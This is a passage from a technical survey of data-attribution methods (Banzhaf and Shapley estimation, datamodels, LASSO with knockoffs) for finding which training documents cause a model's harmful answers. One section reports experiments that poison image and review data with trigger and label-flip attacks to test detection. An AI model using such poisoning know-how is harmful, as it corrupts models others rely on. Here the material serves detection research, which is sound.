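For each document, the method in *Faster Approximation* uses only the average output of the runs that include it. These averages are enough to rank the documents, but not to determine their values. Li and Yu solve this by adding an imaginary document with no content, which the experimenter records as included or left out without changing the training data. Its true value is zero, so its average is the baseline to subtract from the others. In the Banzhaf case, if the runs with document A average 40 per cent and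 the runs with the imaginary document average 30 per cent, the value of A is twice the difference, or 20 percentage points.

### Least squares on paired subsets

A difference of means ignores which other documents were in each run. A regression uses this information. If a gardening document often happens to accompany A, the runs in which only one of them is present show which of the two matters. It is the same least-squares fit as before, with the same ±1/2 codes, but over the m sampled runs instead of all 2ⁿ subsets. Once there are many more runs than documents, the variance of each slope is roughly

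(4/m) × the mean squared residual of the best linear fit over all subsets.

In the example, the mean squared residual is 175, so the estimate for each document has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The effects of A, B and C no longer add error to the estimates for the gardening documents. The remaining error comes from the part of the outcome that no set of slopes can reproduce.

For each random subset, *Kernel Banzhaf* also trains on the complement, which is the set of documents the subset left out. If one run has A and half of the gardening documents, its partner has B, C and the other half. Every document is then in exactly half of the runs, so the fit needs no intercept. Without this pairing, the fit needs an intercept even with the ±1/2 coding, because the documents will not be in exactly half of the runs.

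Pairing also removes some interactions from the error. The overlap between A and B depends on the product of their codes. Both codes change sign in the complement, so their product stays the same. The overlap therefore shifts both outputs equally and cancels in their difference. Any interaction among an even number of documents cancels in the same way. In the example, pairs of documents account for 150 of the 175, so only the 25 from the group of three remains, and the standard error falls to 0.3 points.

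| Standard error after 2,000 noiseless runs (points) | A or B | C | Gardening document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Monte Carlo | 7.7 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Difference of means | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Least squares | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Least squares with paired subsets | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Pairing each subset with its complement can make a regression with an intercept less accurate. A pair counts as only one independent draw, so unpaired subsets would give better estimates if interactions among odd numbers of documents (three or more) outweighed those among even numbers. For the estimator that multiplies outputs by ±2, Li and colleagues prove that pairing lowers the error whenever the product of v(S) and the output for the complement of S is positive on average. A harmful-answer rate is never negative, so it will nearly always meet that condition.

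Liu and colleagues prove the following guarantee for Kernel Banzhaf. If m is at least of the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(δε), then with probability 1 − δ

the sum of squared errors ≤ ε × γ × the sum of squared Banzhaf values.

For fixed ε and δ, the number of runs needed grows as n log n. It cannot grow more slowly than n, because even an additive outcome has n unknown effects, and finding them takes at least n different runs.

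The factor γ is the sum of squared residuals over all subsets divided by the sum of squared fitted values. Liu and colleagues describe it as a measure of how far v is from additive, but because their regression has no intercept, γ also includes the average output. In the example it is (900 + 175)/425 = 2.5, of which 0.4 comes from interactions and 2.1 from the average rate of 30 per cent. Liu and colleagues report a median γ of around 100 on the datasets where they could compute it, and call this small. With γ at 100, the guarantee would require about 10,000 runs per document to reduce the relative squared error to 0.01. Their experiments did far better than the guarantee implies with only 20 runs per document, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy to expect.

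The proof relies on leverage scores, which measure how much each row of the data can influence a regression's fit at that row. Sampling rows in proportion to their leverage is a standard way to shrink a very large regression without losing much accuracy. Here each row is a training subset, and every subset has the same leverage, n/2ⁿ, so sampling subsets uniformly is already leverage-score sampling.

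In the Shapley regression, a subset's leverage depends on its size, and the total leverage is the same for every size from 1 to n − 1. Leverage-score sampling therefore picks a size uniformly at random and then a random subset of that size. With 100 documents, 2 per cent of the runs use only one document or all but one, compared with about a fifth when sampling by the regression weights. Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter use leverage-score sampling in their Leverage SHAP method. Witter and colleagues found that, at 40 evaluations per unit, Leverage SHAP had about half the average error of Kernel SHAP.

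### What the benchmarks measure

Liu and colleagues compared the estimators on eight datasets, using 20 evaluations of v per unit. They measured the relative squared error, which is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values. These are the medians over 50 trials on three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Units | Separate Monte Carlo | Difference of means | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
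| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

These benchmarks attribute a trained model's prediction to its input features, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, rather than to training documents. Here v(S) is the prediction when other values replace the features outside S. Each evaluation takes little compute and is nearly noiseless because it requires no training. For 1,000 training documents, 20 evaluations per document would require 20,000 training runs. The gains may not carry over to retraining.

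The outcomes in these benchmarks also seem to have been close to additive, which favours regression. For an additive outcome, the difference of means has a relative squared error of about n/m, or 0.05 with 20 evaluations per unit, which is close to what Liu and colleagues measured. If interactions had been as large as a γ of 100 suggests, the error would have been around 5, so most of that γ must have come from the average output. Near-additivity also explains why separate Monte Carlo beat the difference of means on all eight datasets. When a feature has almost the same effect in every subset, a few pairs are enough to measure it. In Wang and Jia's test, which retrained a logistic regression on subsets of ten synthetic data points, the difference of means converged much faster than separate Monte Carlo.

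As Liu and colleagues added more random noise to each evaluation, Kernel Banzhaf's lead over the difference of means shrank and eventually disappeared. Separate Monte Carlo did worst at every noise level, since each of its differences contains the noise of two evaluations. Retraining adds similar noise because its results vary with the random seed.

Another reason for caution comes from *One Sample Fits All*, in which Li and Yu retrained small neural networks on subsets of 24 examples, with the seed fixed. Their size-by-size difference of means estimated the Shapley value more accurately than all the methods they compared it with, including Kernel SHAP, which is a regression. On feature attribution, Witter and colleagues found a method based on linear regression more accurate. With 40 evaluations per feature, its average relative squared error was 0.0003, against 0.06 for the size-by-size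 method. The two results are hard to compare because the budgets were very different, with up to 20,000 evaluations per example in the first study. Still, a network's loss can change a great deal with the amount of training data, and comparing runs by size accounts for that in a way that a straight-line fit does not.

### Correcting a surrogate on held-out runs

Least squares leaves an error that depends on how badly a linear function fits v. A more flexible function might fit better, but its predictions could be wrong in ways that distort the values. Witter and colleagues deal with this by fitting a surrogate f to some of the runs and using the others to correct it. For the Banzhaf value with uniformly drawn subsets,

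estimate for i = (Banzhaf value of i for f) + the average, over held-out runs, of ±2 × [v(S) − f(S)],

with a plus sign if the run contains i and a minus sign if it does not. This works because the Banzhaf value is linear, so a document's value for v is its value for f plus its value for the difference v − f. The estimate is unbiased however bad the surrogate is, provided that the runs used for the correction played no part in fitting it. A bad surrogate only makes the estimate noisier.

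Cross-fitting uses every run for both fitting and correction, so holding out runs doesn't waste them. In the experiments, Witter and colleagues divided the runs into ten groups, fitted a surrogate to nine of them, corrected it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been used for correction. They prove that with k groups and at least k²n/(εδ) runs, the sum of squared errors is at most 4ε times the mean squared error of the worst surrogate (the factor of 4 is for the Banzhaf value), with probability 1 − δ. With ten groups, k² is 100, so this guarantee too is much more pessimistic than the experimental results.

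The surrogate must be a function whose Banzhaf or Shapley values are easy to compute. For a linear function, these values are the slopes. Witter and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for decision trees, which can represent a rule such as "the rate is high if A or B is present and C is absent". A tree that learned this rule would leave almost nothing to correct. Cross-fitting matters more for trees, which tend to overfit their training runs. It improved the estimates in 90 of 112 comparisons that used trees, but in only 53 of 112 that used linear surrogates.

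With 40 evaluations per feature, the tree version had an average relative squared error of 0.00014 for Shapley values, against 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP. For semivalues in general, Witter and colleagues report an error 390 times lower than the best earlier method's. That figure comes entirely from tests in which the model being explained was a random forest. Random forests average decision trees, so a tree-based surrogate had an unusual advantage. The tree version also did worse than Kernel SHAP when evaluations were scarce. Evaluations usually are scarce when each one is a training run, so a linear surrogate is probably safer in that case.

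### Choosing the subsets as well as the surrogate

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that most of these estimators have the same leading error term. Let q(S) be the probability of drawing subset S, and let cᵢ(S) be the factor that turns an average of outputs into the value of i. For the Banzhaf value with uniform sampling, this is again ±2. Summed over the documents, the expected squared error is then approximately

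(1/m) × the sum, over i, of the variance of cᵢ(S) × [v(S) − hᵢ(S)],

where hᵢ is a surrogate, whether or not anyone fitted one deliberately. Averaging the outputs multiplied by ±2 amounts to using a surrogate of zero. For the difference of means, the surrogate is the mean output of the runs with i or without i, whichever applies. For least squares, it is the best linear fit. This explains the pattern that Li and colleagues had noticed. The difference of means implicitly subtracts an average from every output, and the unbiased version subtracts nothing.

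The approximation holds once m exceeds n by a factor that grows as a power of log n. In that range, only a better surrogate or a different choice of subsets can reduce the error. EASE (Efficiency-Aware Surrogate-adjusted Estimator) changes both. It uses 20 per cent of the runs for a pilot sample, fits a surrogate, and finds the subset sizes at which the surrogate's errors contribute most to the formula. It then draws the remaining subsets with more weight on those sizes, and uses cross-fitting to fit and correct a new surrogate. The new fit minimises the leading error, whereas Witter and colleagues minimise the surrogate's ordinary squared error.

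In artificial games with 40 units, EASE estimated Shapley values with lower error than earlier methods that used the same kind of surrogate. Its advantage over Witter and colleagues' method was smaller in games where single units and pairs explained more of the outcome. For weighted Banzhaf values, including the ordinary Banzhaf value, EASE's error was competitive but not always the lowest.

Two of the tests involved retraining. Liu, Lee and colleagues treated the 50 US states as units, trained models on census data from subsets of them, and measured how well each model predicted whether people in Pennsylvania earned more than $50,000. EASE gave the most accurate Shapley values over most of the range of budgets, which went up to 10,000 training runs. But these models were logistic regressions and small tree-based models, quick enough to train 200,000 times for the reference values. The paper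 has no comparable test for the Banzhaf value, so there is less reason to take on EASE's extra complexity when estimating it.

### Fewer runs than documents

A fine-tuning set may contain 100,000 documents while the budget covers only 1,000 training runs. Ordinary least squares then has infinitely many solutions that fit the runs perfectly. The difference of means can still be computed for each document, but with so many documents, some will get large estimates by chance. If A, B and C were mixed with 100,000 gardening documents, the estimate for each gardening document would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the largest error would be around 7. A and B would still stand out at 20 points each, but a document with a true value of 3 could not be distinguished from gardening documents with large errors.

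LASSO regression can give more accurate estimates if only a few documents matter, because its penalty sets most slopes to exactly zero. Once the fit includes A, B and C and sets the rest to zero, the effects of those three no longer add noise to the other estimates, and the typical error for a gardening document falls from 1.5 points to about 0.8. This makes a document with a small effect easier to detect.

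Lin and colleagues prove that if only k of the n documents have non-zero values, the LASSO's total error after m training runs is at most a constant times √(k log n / m), for a suitable penalty strength. The number of runs therefore only needs to grow in proportion to k log n, rather than n. A similar result holds if a few documents account for nearly all of the effect. The theorem limits only the total error, so a document with a small effect can still get a slope of zero.

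The method can also miss the effect of near-duplicates. Suppose ten documents have the same content and any one of them is enough to raise the rate by 60 points. A single copy makes a difference only when the other nine are absent, so its Banzhaf value is 60/512, or 0.12 points, and the LASSO would almost certainly set all ten slopes to zero. With an inclusion probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, each copy would have a value of 23 points. Lin and colleagues mix several inclusion probabilities because no one can know in advance at which subset sizes a document will matter.

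Lin and colleagues limit false positives with knockoffs, which work much like Li and Yu's imaginary document. They pair each real document with a fake one, which is marked as included or left out at random with the same probability but never used in training. Any positive slope on a fake document is therefore due to chance. They set negative slopes to zero, then subtract the fake document's slope from the real one's. For documents with no effect, the result is as likely to be negative as positive, so they use the number of large negative results to estimate how many of the large positive ones are false. They set the cut-off so that the estimated share of false positives stays below a chosen limit.

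They tested the method by poisoning training data and checking whether it identified the poisoned units that caused a given wrong prediction. Precision is the percentage of selected units that were poisoned, and recall is the percentage of poisoned units that the method selected.

| Training data | Units | Poisoned units | Models trained | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, "Poison Frogs" attack | 4,960 images | 10 | about 980 | 96 | 100 |
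| CIFAR-10 photographs, trigger attack | 50,000 images | 50 | about 12,500 | 97 | 54 |
| EMNIST handwriting, flipped labels | 3,578 contributors | 10 | about 1,900 | 100 | 79 |
| ImageNet photographs, trigger attack | 5,025 web sources | 5 | about 740 | 100 | 78 |

All four tests used fewer models than units, and almost every unit the method selected was poisoned. In three of the tests, though, it missed between a fifth and a half of the poisoned units, so a document it does not select may still be responsible. Lin and colleagues also chose the number of runs based on the number of poisoned units, which a real investigator would not know. For ImageNet, they saved time by fine-tuning the full model on each subset instead of training from scratch. The full model had already been trained on the poisoned images, so the fine-tuned models' outputs may differ from those of models trained on the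 subset alone.

When documents come from identifiable sources, a two-level design can reduce the number of runs further. The experimenter draws sources at random, then documents within the chosen sources. The experimenter then fits one regression to find the suspicious sources and a second, using the same models, to look for individual documents inside them. Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 Amazon reviewers into 300 groups and poisoned the data in two of the groups. With about 1,500 models, the two-level design found 60 per cent of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false alarms, while the ordinary design had not yet found any.

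## Datamodels: the regression applied to neural networks

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained about four million image classifiers on random subsets of two datasets and fitted regressions to the classifiers' outputs. They define a datamodel as a function that predicts a trained model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. Their datamodels were linear, with one weight for each training image. The networks were small even for 2022, which made so many runs practical.

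Most of the results concern CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each of 300,000 runs drew a random subset of exactly half the training images, trained a network on it and recorded the network's output for every image. A run took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them could train 40,000 networks a day and finish all 300,000 in about a week. Another 150,000 runs trained networks on halves of a satellite-image dataset with 21,404 training images.

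Each test image needs its own regression, because a training image that helps a network recognise a particular cat may not help it recognise a lorry. The training runs are the same for every test image, so Ilyas and colleagues could use one pool of 300,000 networks to fit 10,000 datamodels for the test images and 50,000 for the training images. For each training image, they used only the networks that had not trained on it. Each extra target requires one more evaluation per network and one more regression. Ilyas and colleagues had to store only the subsets and the outputs, but an investigator who might later want to test new prompts on a language model would also have to keep the trained models.

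### The output and the fit

The output was the correct-class margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. It is positive when the network is right. Recording only whether the network was right would have left the regression no variation to fit for over 30 per cent of the test images, because either every network was right or every network was wrong. Margins also suit least squares better. Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on a single subset and checked the distribution of four different outputs for each image, and only the margin was normally distributed.

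Saunshi and colleagues suggest another reason why margins work well. Suppose a network recognises an image whenever more than half of a group of related images is in the training set. If most of the group is present, removing one image changes nothing, but removing many makes the network fail. The effect of removing a large part of the group can then exceed the sum of the effects of removing each image alone, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number removed. Suppose instead that the probability of a correct answer rises more gradually, along a logistic curve, with the share of the group that is present. The log-odds of a correct answer, which behave much like a margin, are then an exactly linear function of that share, so the effects of removing images add up.

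Ilyas and colleagues fitted the weights by LASSO and chose the strength of the penalty separately for each image, using 50,000 of the runs as a validation set. Even with 300,000 runs, or six per training image, an unpenalised fit predicted new runs less accurately than a penalised fit to 10,000. Ordinary least squares with n weights and m runs adds a prediction error of about n/(m − n) times the variance that the fit cannot explain. That factor is a fifth here, and the unexplained variance includes all the training noise.

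### How well the datamodels predicted new runs

On new random subsets of the same size, the correlation between predicted and measured margins was above 0.99. But each measured margin was an average over 100 networks trained on the same subset, which removes nearly all the training noise. The correlation also pools all the test images, and some are easy for almost any network while others are hard, so a prediction that used only each image's average margin and ignored the training subset would already correlate with the outcomes. The same would happen with prompts if nearly every model refused some of them and hardly any refused the others. Ilyas and colleagues plotted three images separately, and the predictions tracked the outcomes within each one.

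In another test, they computed the correlation for each image separately and averaged the results, apparently using single training runs. The figures are much lower:

| Method | Runs | Output used in the fit | Rank correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 25,000 | right or wrong | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | right or wrong | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | margin | 0.21 | 0.65 |
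| LASSO | 100,000 | margin | 0.32 | 0.72 |

AUC is the probability that the method predicts a higher output for a network that got the image right than for one that got it wrong, so 0.5 is chance. Switching to margins helped more than quadrupling the number of runs. A correlation of 0.32 with single runs is compatible with accurate weights, because weights can't predict the effect of the random seed. But someone who trains one model on a new subset should expect a result closer to 0.32 than to 0.99.

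Ilyas and colleagues found that the prediction error kept falling as they added runs, and levelled off only with many more runs than earlier studies had used. Those studies had typically used fewer runs than there were training images.

Saunshi and colleagues found a cheaper way to check whether a linear fit can work at all. They train pairs of networks on subsets that overlap to a chosen degree ρ, where 0 means that the two subsets are drawn independently and 1 means that they are identical. The average product of the two outputs is

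B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

B₀ is the square of the average output, B₁ is the variance that the best linear fit explains, and each later term B_k is the variance due to interactions among k units. Measuring the average product at a few values of ρ gives estimates of B₀, B₁ and the total. Subtracting B₀ and B₁ from the total leaves the variance that no linear fit can explain. The number of runs needed depends on the precision required, not on the number of training examples.

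For almost half of 1,000 test images, the unexplained part was less than 10 per cent of the total. But that total includes B₀, so an image with a large average margin can score well even if its weights predict little. In the example with documents A, B and C, the unexplained part is 175 out of 1,500, or 12 per cent, although the linear fit misses 29 per cent of the variance. Saunshi and colleagues report that the fit is worst for images that are hard for the networks to decide. Those images have average margins near zero and therefore a small B₀, so they would score worse on this measure even if linear fits explained the same share of their variance as for other images. Subtracting B₀ from the total before dividing avoids the problem.

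### Removing chosen images

Predicting the output of a model trained on another random half of the data is easier than predicting the effect of deleting particular documents. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images from the full training set and trained 20 networks on the rest. They removed the images with the highest weights, those with the lowest weights, or those that other methods rated as most relevant. The predicted change in margin, which is the sum of the removed images' weights, had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured change. In a similar test on 100 satellite images, the correlation was 0.90.

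These training sets contain more than 97 per cent of the images, whereas the sampled ones contain half, and the missing images are related to one another instead of random. The fits could easily have failed under those conditions. But the correlations pool different test images and removals of very different sizes, which tends to raise them. The satellite networks were also poor classifiers, with an accuracy of 34 per cent even when trained on all the data.

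Ilyas and colleagues then looked for removals whose effects the datamodels would predict badly. When they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, the predictions became less precise but still correlated strongly with the outcomes. Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight had almost no effect, as predicted. The correlation was lower, but still high, when they removed images that two gradient-based methods rated as working against the correct answer. The datamodels also predicted outcomes for a different network architecture, though less accurately.

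They also estimated how many training images they would have to remove to make networks misclassify a given test image. They removed the highest-weighted images in batches of eight different sizes, retrained each time and interpolated to find the number at which the average margin reached zero. When they checked these estimates with new runs, only 67 per cent of the test images were misclassified on average. Removing 20 per cent more images raised this to 92 per cent, so they increased every estimate by 20 per cent.

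For about half of the 300 test images, removing a small, chosen set of training images was enough to flip the model's prediction. Ilyas and colleagues

 report the set's size as fewer than 200 images in their introduction and as 250 or fewer in their results, which is at most half a per cent of the training set. For a fifth of the test images, removing 40 or fewer was enough, whereas the best of the other methods needed to remove more than 600 to flip as many predictions. Mislabelling training images had a stronger effect than removing them, and for half of the test images, mislabelling 35 was enough. These numbers are upper bounds, because a better choice of images might need fewer. The same procedure would work for a harmful answer. An investigator would remove the highest-weighted documents in growing batches until retrained models stopped giving that answer.

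### What the inclusion fraction changes

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with subsets containing 10, 20 and 75 per cent of the images. They trained more networks at the smaller fractions, up to 1.5 million at 10 per cent, so that training took about the same amount of computation at 10, 20 and 50 per cent.

At every fraction, the training images with the largest weights tended to resemble the test image, but the fraction affected which images these were. For one test image, the 10 per cent datamodel found near-duplicates that the 50 per cent datamodel missed, and for other images the reverse happened. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to differences in how many training images support a prediction. A typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky has many similar images in the training set. Half of them are enough for a network to recognise it, so no single one makes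 much difference unless the subsets are small. An unusual photograph may depend on only a few training images, which small subsets seldom contain.

Two simple cases show how large the change can be. One is the earlier example in which any one of ten near-duplicate documents is enough to raise the harmful-answer rate by 60 points. In the other, the rate rises by 60 points only if three particular documents are all present. Each document's weight, in percentage points, is:

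| Inclusion fraction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten is enough | 23 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| All three are needed | 0.6 | 2.4 | 15 | 34 |

Finding both groups would take more than one fraction. Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that replaced the neural network with a linear regression. Some features were more common than others in the training points, and the test was to predict the effect of removing every point with a given feature. Small fractions gave the best predictions for common features and large fractions for rare ones.

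Small subsets also produce worse models. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72 per cent with a tenth of the images, 90 per cent with half and 93 per cent with all of them. Weights from the smallest subsets describe how images affect a much weaker classifier than the one trained on all the images. A language model fine-tuned on a tenth of its documents might never acquire the behaviour being investigated. For the removal tests, Ilyas and colleagues relied mainly on the 50 per cent datamodels for CIFAR-10 and the 75 per cent ones for satellite images. Datamodels from the other fractions also gave predictions that correlated with the outcomes, but each did better on some kinds of removal and worse on others.

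### How the fitted weights differ from Banzhaf values

If each image were included independently with probability one half, subsets would average 25,000 images, with a standard deviation of 112. Because this spread is small, fixing the size at exactly 25,000 has almost no effect on the differences between weights, which remain close to the differences between Banzhaf values. But fixing the size leaves the overall level of the weights undetermined, as in the earlier example with two-document subsets.

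The LASSO penalty then sets the level by selecting, among fits that predict equally well, the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which is the one whose median weight is zero. This is the right choice if most training examples are irrelevant, like the gardening documents. But if the only documents are A, B and C and every subset contains two of them, a light penalty gives weights of 0, 0 and −40, which wrongly makes the two harmful documents appear to have no effect.

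The level doesn't affect rankings, but it can affect predictions of removals, because an error of 0.001 in every weight adds up to 1.3 units of margin over 1,280 images. Ilyas and colleagues argue that least squares on half-size subsets gives the same weights as a difference of means, apart from a constant factor. Their proof inverts a matrix that has no inverse because the level is undetermined. The result still holds for the solution whose weights add up to zero.

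If the inclusion fraction is not one half, the weights estimate a weighted Banzhaf value instead. This can change the ranking completely, as the table of the two document groups shows.

The LASSO also shrinks every weight by the same amount. Saunshi and colleagues' formula gives this amount as λ / [2p(1 − p)] for a penalty of strength λ, an inclusion fraction p and an unlimited number of runs, which is 2λ at p = 0.5 and about 5.6λ at p = 0.1. A document with a small effect on each of 200 prompts might therefore get a weight of zero on every one of them. Averaging those weights would miss the document, but a regression on the average rate, which is less noisy and needs a lighter penalty, would detect it.

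Ilyas and colleagues suggest using the LASSO only to select the training examples that matter, then refitting their weights. They warn that selecting and refitting on the same runs gives misleading confidence intervals. An experimenter with enough compute for more runs can avoid this by refitting on new ones.

### Language models

Language models take much longer than 17 seconds to train, so studies of them have used far fewer runs. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, into 232,585 sequences and trained models from scratch on 100 random halves. *Bergson* (2026) includes a test with 400 fine-tuning runs of GPT-2. Both used the runs to check weights estimated from gradients, not to fit weights. With 100 runs, a difference of means for each of the 232,585 sequences would be almost useless, because the largest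 chance error would be nearly one standard deviation of the output.

Researchers who want a weight for every document have therefore replaced retraining with an approximation. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) used gradients to estimate linear datamodels for about 217 million passages of web text, then trained language models on the passages with the best weights. On a range of benchmarks, these models did as well as models trained on randomly chosen text with twice as much computation. This shows that the weights are useful for choosing data, but not that they match the weights retraining would give.

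In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) apply the LASSO to 1,000 subsets of 11.4 million training examples. The procedure they describe requires no retrained models, although they write in their introduction that they fit their method to the results of retraining. For each subset, they learn a small adjustment to the internal activations of one fixed model that makes it better at predicting the subset's text. They treat the adjusted model as a substitute for one trained on that subset. The adjustments are also trained to have additive effects, so a good linear fit to the adjusted models' outputs is not evidence that the effects of real training are additive.

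Studies of pre-training data do retrain, but they usually vary how much of each source goes into the mixture instead of including or excluding it. *RegMix* (2024), an early example, varied the proportions of 17 sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub. *Organize the Web* (2025) trained 512 models of 50 million parameters on random mixtures of web domains and predicted performance from the proportions. *QuaDMix* (2025) used 3,000 small runs to relate performance to the settings of a data-selection rule, and decision trees predicted the results better than a linear method. Regressions on proportions do not give Banzhaf values, because the proportions must add up to one and the effect of raising one source's share therefore depends on which other sources' shares fall.

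Merging models could reduce the compute needed for subset experiments. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) trained separate models on parts of a dataset and merged them to imitate a model trained on several parts together. In one test with 15 mixtures of two sources each, the merged models' scores had a correlation of 0.989 with those of models trained on the mixtures, compared with 0.81 for another way of merging. The scores measured how well the models predicted text, and merging may not preserve refusals or harmful answers as well.

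In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fit datamodels to language models by actually retraining the models with different groups of examples included. In one experiment, they divided the training examples into 24 groups, each teaching one step of an arithmetic task, and trained small transformers from scratch on subsets of these groups. A linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.69 after 512 runs and 0.67 after 1,024. More runs hardly helped because the groups were designed to interact. Some taught the same step, and the models needed several different steps to answer a question. Six datamodels that allow for interactions had errors between 0.07 and 0.35 after 1,024 runs.

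The linear fit did better in settings that were not built around interactions. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on subsets of invented facts about sport and music. The linear datamodel explained 58 per cent of the variance on new subsets, compared with 67 per cent for a single model with interactions. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model, to sort news articles by topic. With 128 runs, the typical relative error in the estimated Banzhaf values was 17.0 per cent for the linear fit and 16.3 per cent for the best of the five datamodels they compared. For Shapley values, the errors were 36 and 33 per cent respectively.

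## What training randomness does to the weights

The error calculations have so far assumed that training a model on subset S gives v(S) exactly. In practice, a single run gives

Y(S) = v(S) + seed noise,

where the noise averages to zero over seeds. As long as the seeds have nothing to do with the choice of subsets, this noise does not bias the slopes. It only makes them less precise.

### The standard error of a slope

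Suppose that there are m runs, that each run includes each document with probability one half, and that m is much larger than the number of documents n. A run's output differs from the best linear prediction because the documents interact and because of the seed. The noise averages to zero for every subset, so it is uncorrelated with the interactions and the two variances add up:

σ² = mean squared residual of the best linear fit + average seed variance.

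Once the regression has accounted for the other documents, the slope of document i is a comparison between the roughly m/2 runs that contain it and the roughly m/2 that do not. The mean of each group has a variance of about σ²/(m/2). The variance of the difference is therefore 4σ²/m, and

standard error of a slope ≈ 2σ/√m.

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. If m is not much larger than n, replacing m with m − n gives a better approximation. For an inclusion probability p, the standard error is σ/√(m p(1 − p)), so for the same σ it is two thirds larger at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.5.

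In the earlier example, two near-duplicate harmful documents (A and B) and a document of refusals (C) were mixed with 97 gardening documents, and the budget was 2,000 runs. Suppose now that the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Interactions contribute 175 to σ² and the seeds contribute 100. These are the standard errors, in percentage points:

| Method | A, no noise | A, with noise | Gardening document, no noise | Gardening document, with noise |
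|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Monte Carlo | 7.7 | 8.9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Difference of means | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Least squares | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Least squares with paired subsets | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Separate Monte Carlo loses the most accuracy, and its estimates for the gardening documents are no longer exact. Pairing each subset with its complement still helps, but less than before, because it cancels interactions but not noise. With a standard deviation of 30 points between seeds, the last three methods would have standard errors of 1.7, 1.5 and 1.4 points for a gardening document. This is why Liu and colleagues found that Kernel Banzhaf lost its advantage over the difference of means as they added noise.

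### New subsets or more seeds

It may seem sensible to train several models on each subset and average their outputs before fitting the regression. For a fixed number of runs, this makes the slopes less precise. With k seeds per subset, the budget covers only m/k subsets. Averaging divides the seed variance by k, so the variance of a slope is

(4k/m) × [mean squared residual + seed variance/k] = (4/m) × [k × mean squared residual + seed variance].

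The seeds contribute the same amount for every k, while the contribution of the interactions grows in proportion to k, so one seed per subset is best. In the example, using five seeds on each of 400 subsets would raise the standard error from 0.7 points to about 1.6. Even if the documents did not interact, repeating seeds would gain nothing and would leave fewer subsets from which to separate the documents' effects.

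If every run has a new seed, averaging over subsets also averages over seeds, so the regression does not need an accurate estimate of v(S) for any particular subset. Wang and Jia present the problem differently. They write that estimating v(S) accurately requires several compute-intensive runs on the same subset, and that using only one or a few leaves a lot of noise, so they look for a semivalue that tolerates this noise.

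Training more than one model on the same subset is still useful for measuring training noise. If an experimenter trains two models with different seeds on each of 100 subsets, half the average squared difference between the paired models' outputs estimates the seed variance. Without that estimate, a low R-squared could mean either that documents interact or that training is noisy. In the example, the regression leaves a variance of 275 unexplained, and the repeated runs would show that about 100 of it is noise.

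Testing a particular deletion also requires training with many random seeds. To measure the effect of removing one document from the full set with a standard error of 2 points, the experimenter would need to train 50 models with the document and 50 without it. Those 100 runs measure the effect of only that deletion, whereas the regression estimates slopes for all 100 documents from 2,000 runs.

### How much rankings changed between seeds

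Wang and Jia tested how far the seed alone can change a ranking. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, gave 10 per cent of them wrong labels, and used a small neural network's accuracy as the output. For each kind of value, they drew 50,000 training subsets and trained five networks on each with different seeds, which gave five complete sets of estimates. They compared the rankings of 20 images, five of them mislabelled.

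| Value | Average rank correlation between seeds |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf | 0.856 |

For both leave-one-out and Shapley values, the rankings from different seeds were almost unrelated. Wang and Jia compared five rankings for each method and found that fewer than 10 per cent of the images in the top half of one ranking were also in the top half of the other four. Chance alone would give about 6 per cent.

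Much of the difference comes from how Wang and Jia estimated the values. With 50,000 runs, they could train on each leave-one-out set about 25 times. For the Shapley value, they added images one at a time in random order. The 50,000 runs allow 25 such orders, so each image's value is an average of 25 noisy differences. For the Banzhaf value, they used the difference of means, which uses all 50,000 runs for every image. If seeds add the same amount of noise to every run, the standard deviation of that noise is about 32 times as large in the Shapley estimates as in the Banzhaf estimates. Methods that reuse runs for the Shapley value, such as Li and Yu's size-by-size comparison, would have narrowed the gap. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results depend partly on the estimators and say they used the best ones known.

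The 0.856 may also be too high as a measure of reliability, because all five sets of estimates use the same subsets. If an image appeared mostly in subsets that trained well for other reasons, its estimate would be too high in all five. Drawing new subsets for each seed would have removed this shared error. However, the Shapley estimates also used the same subsets for every seed and still hardly agreed with each other.

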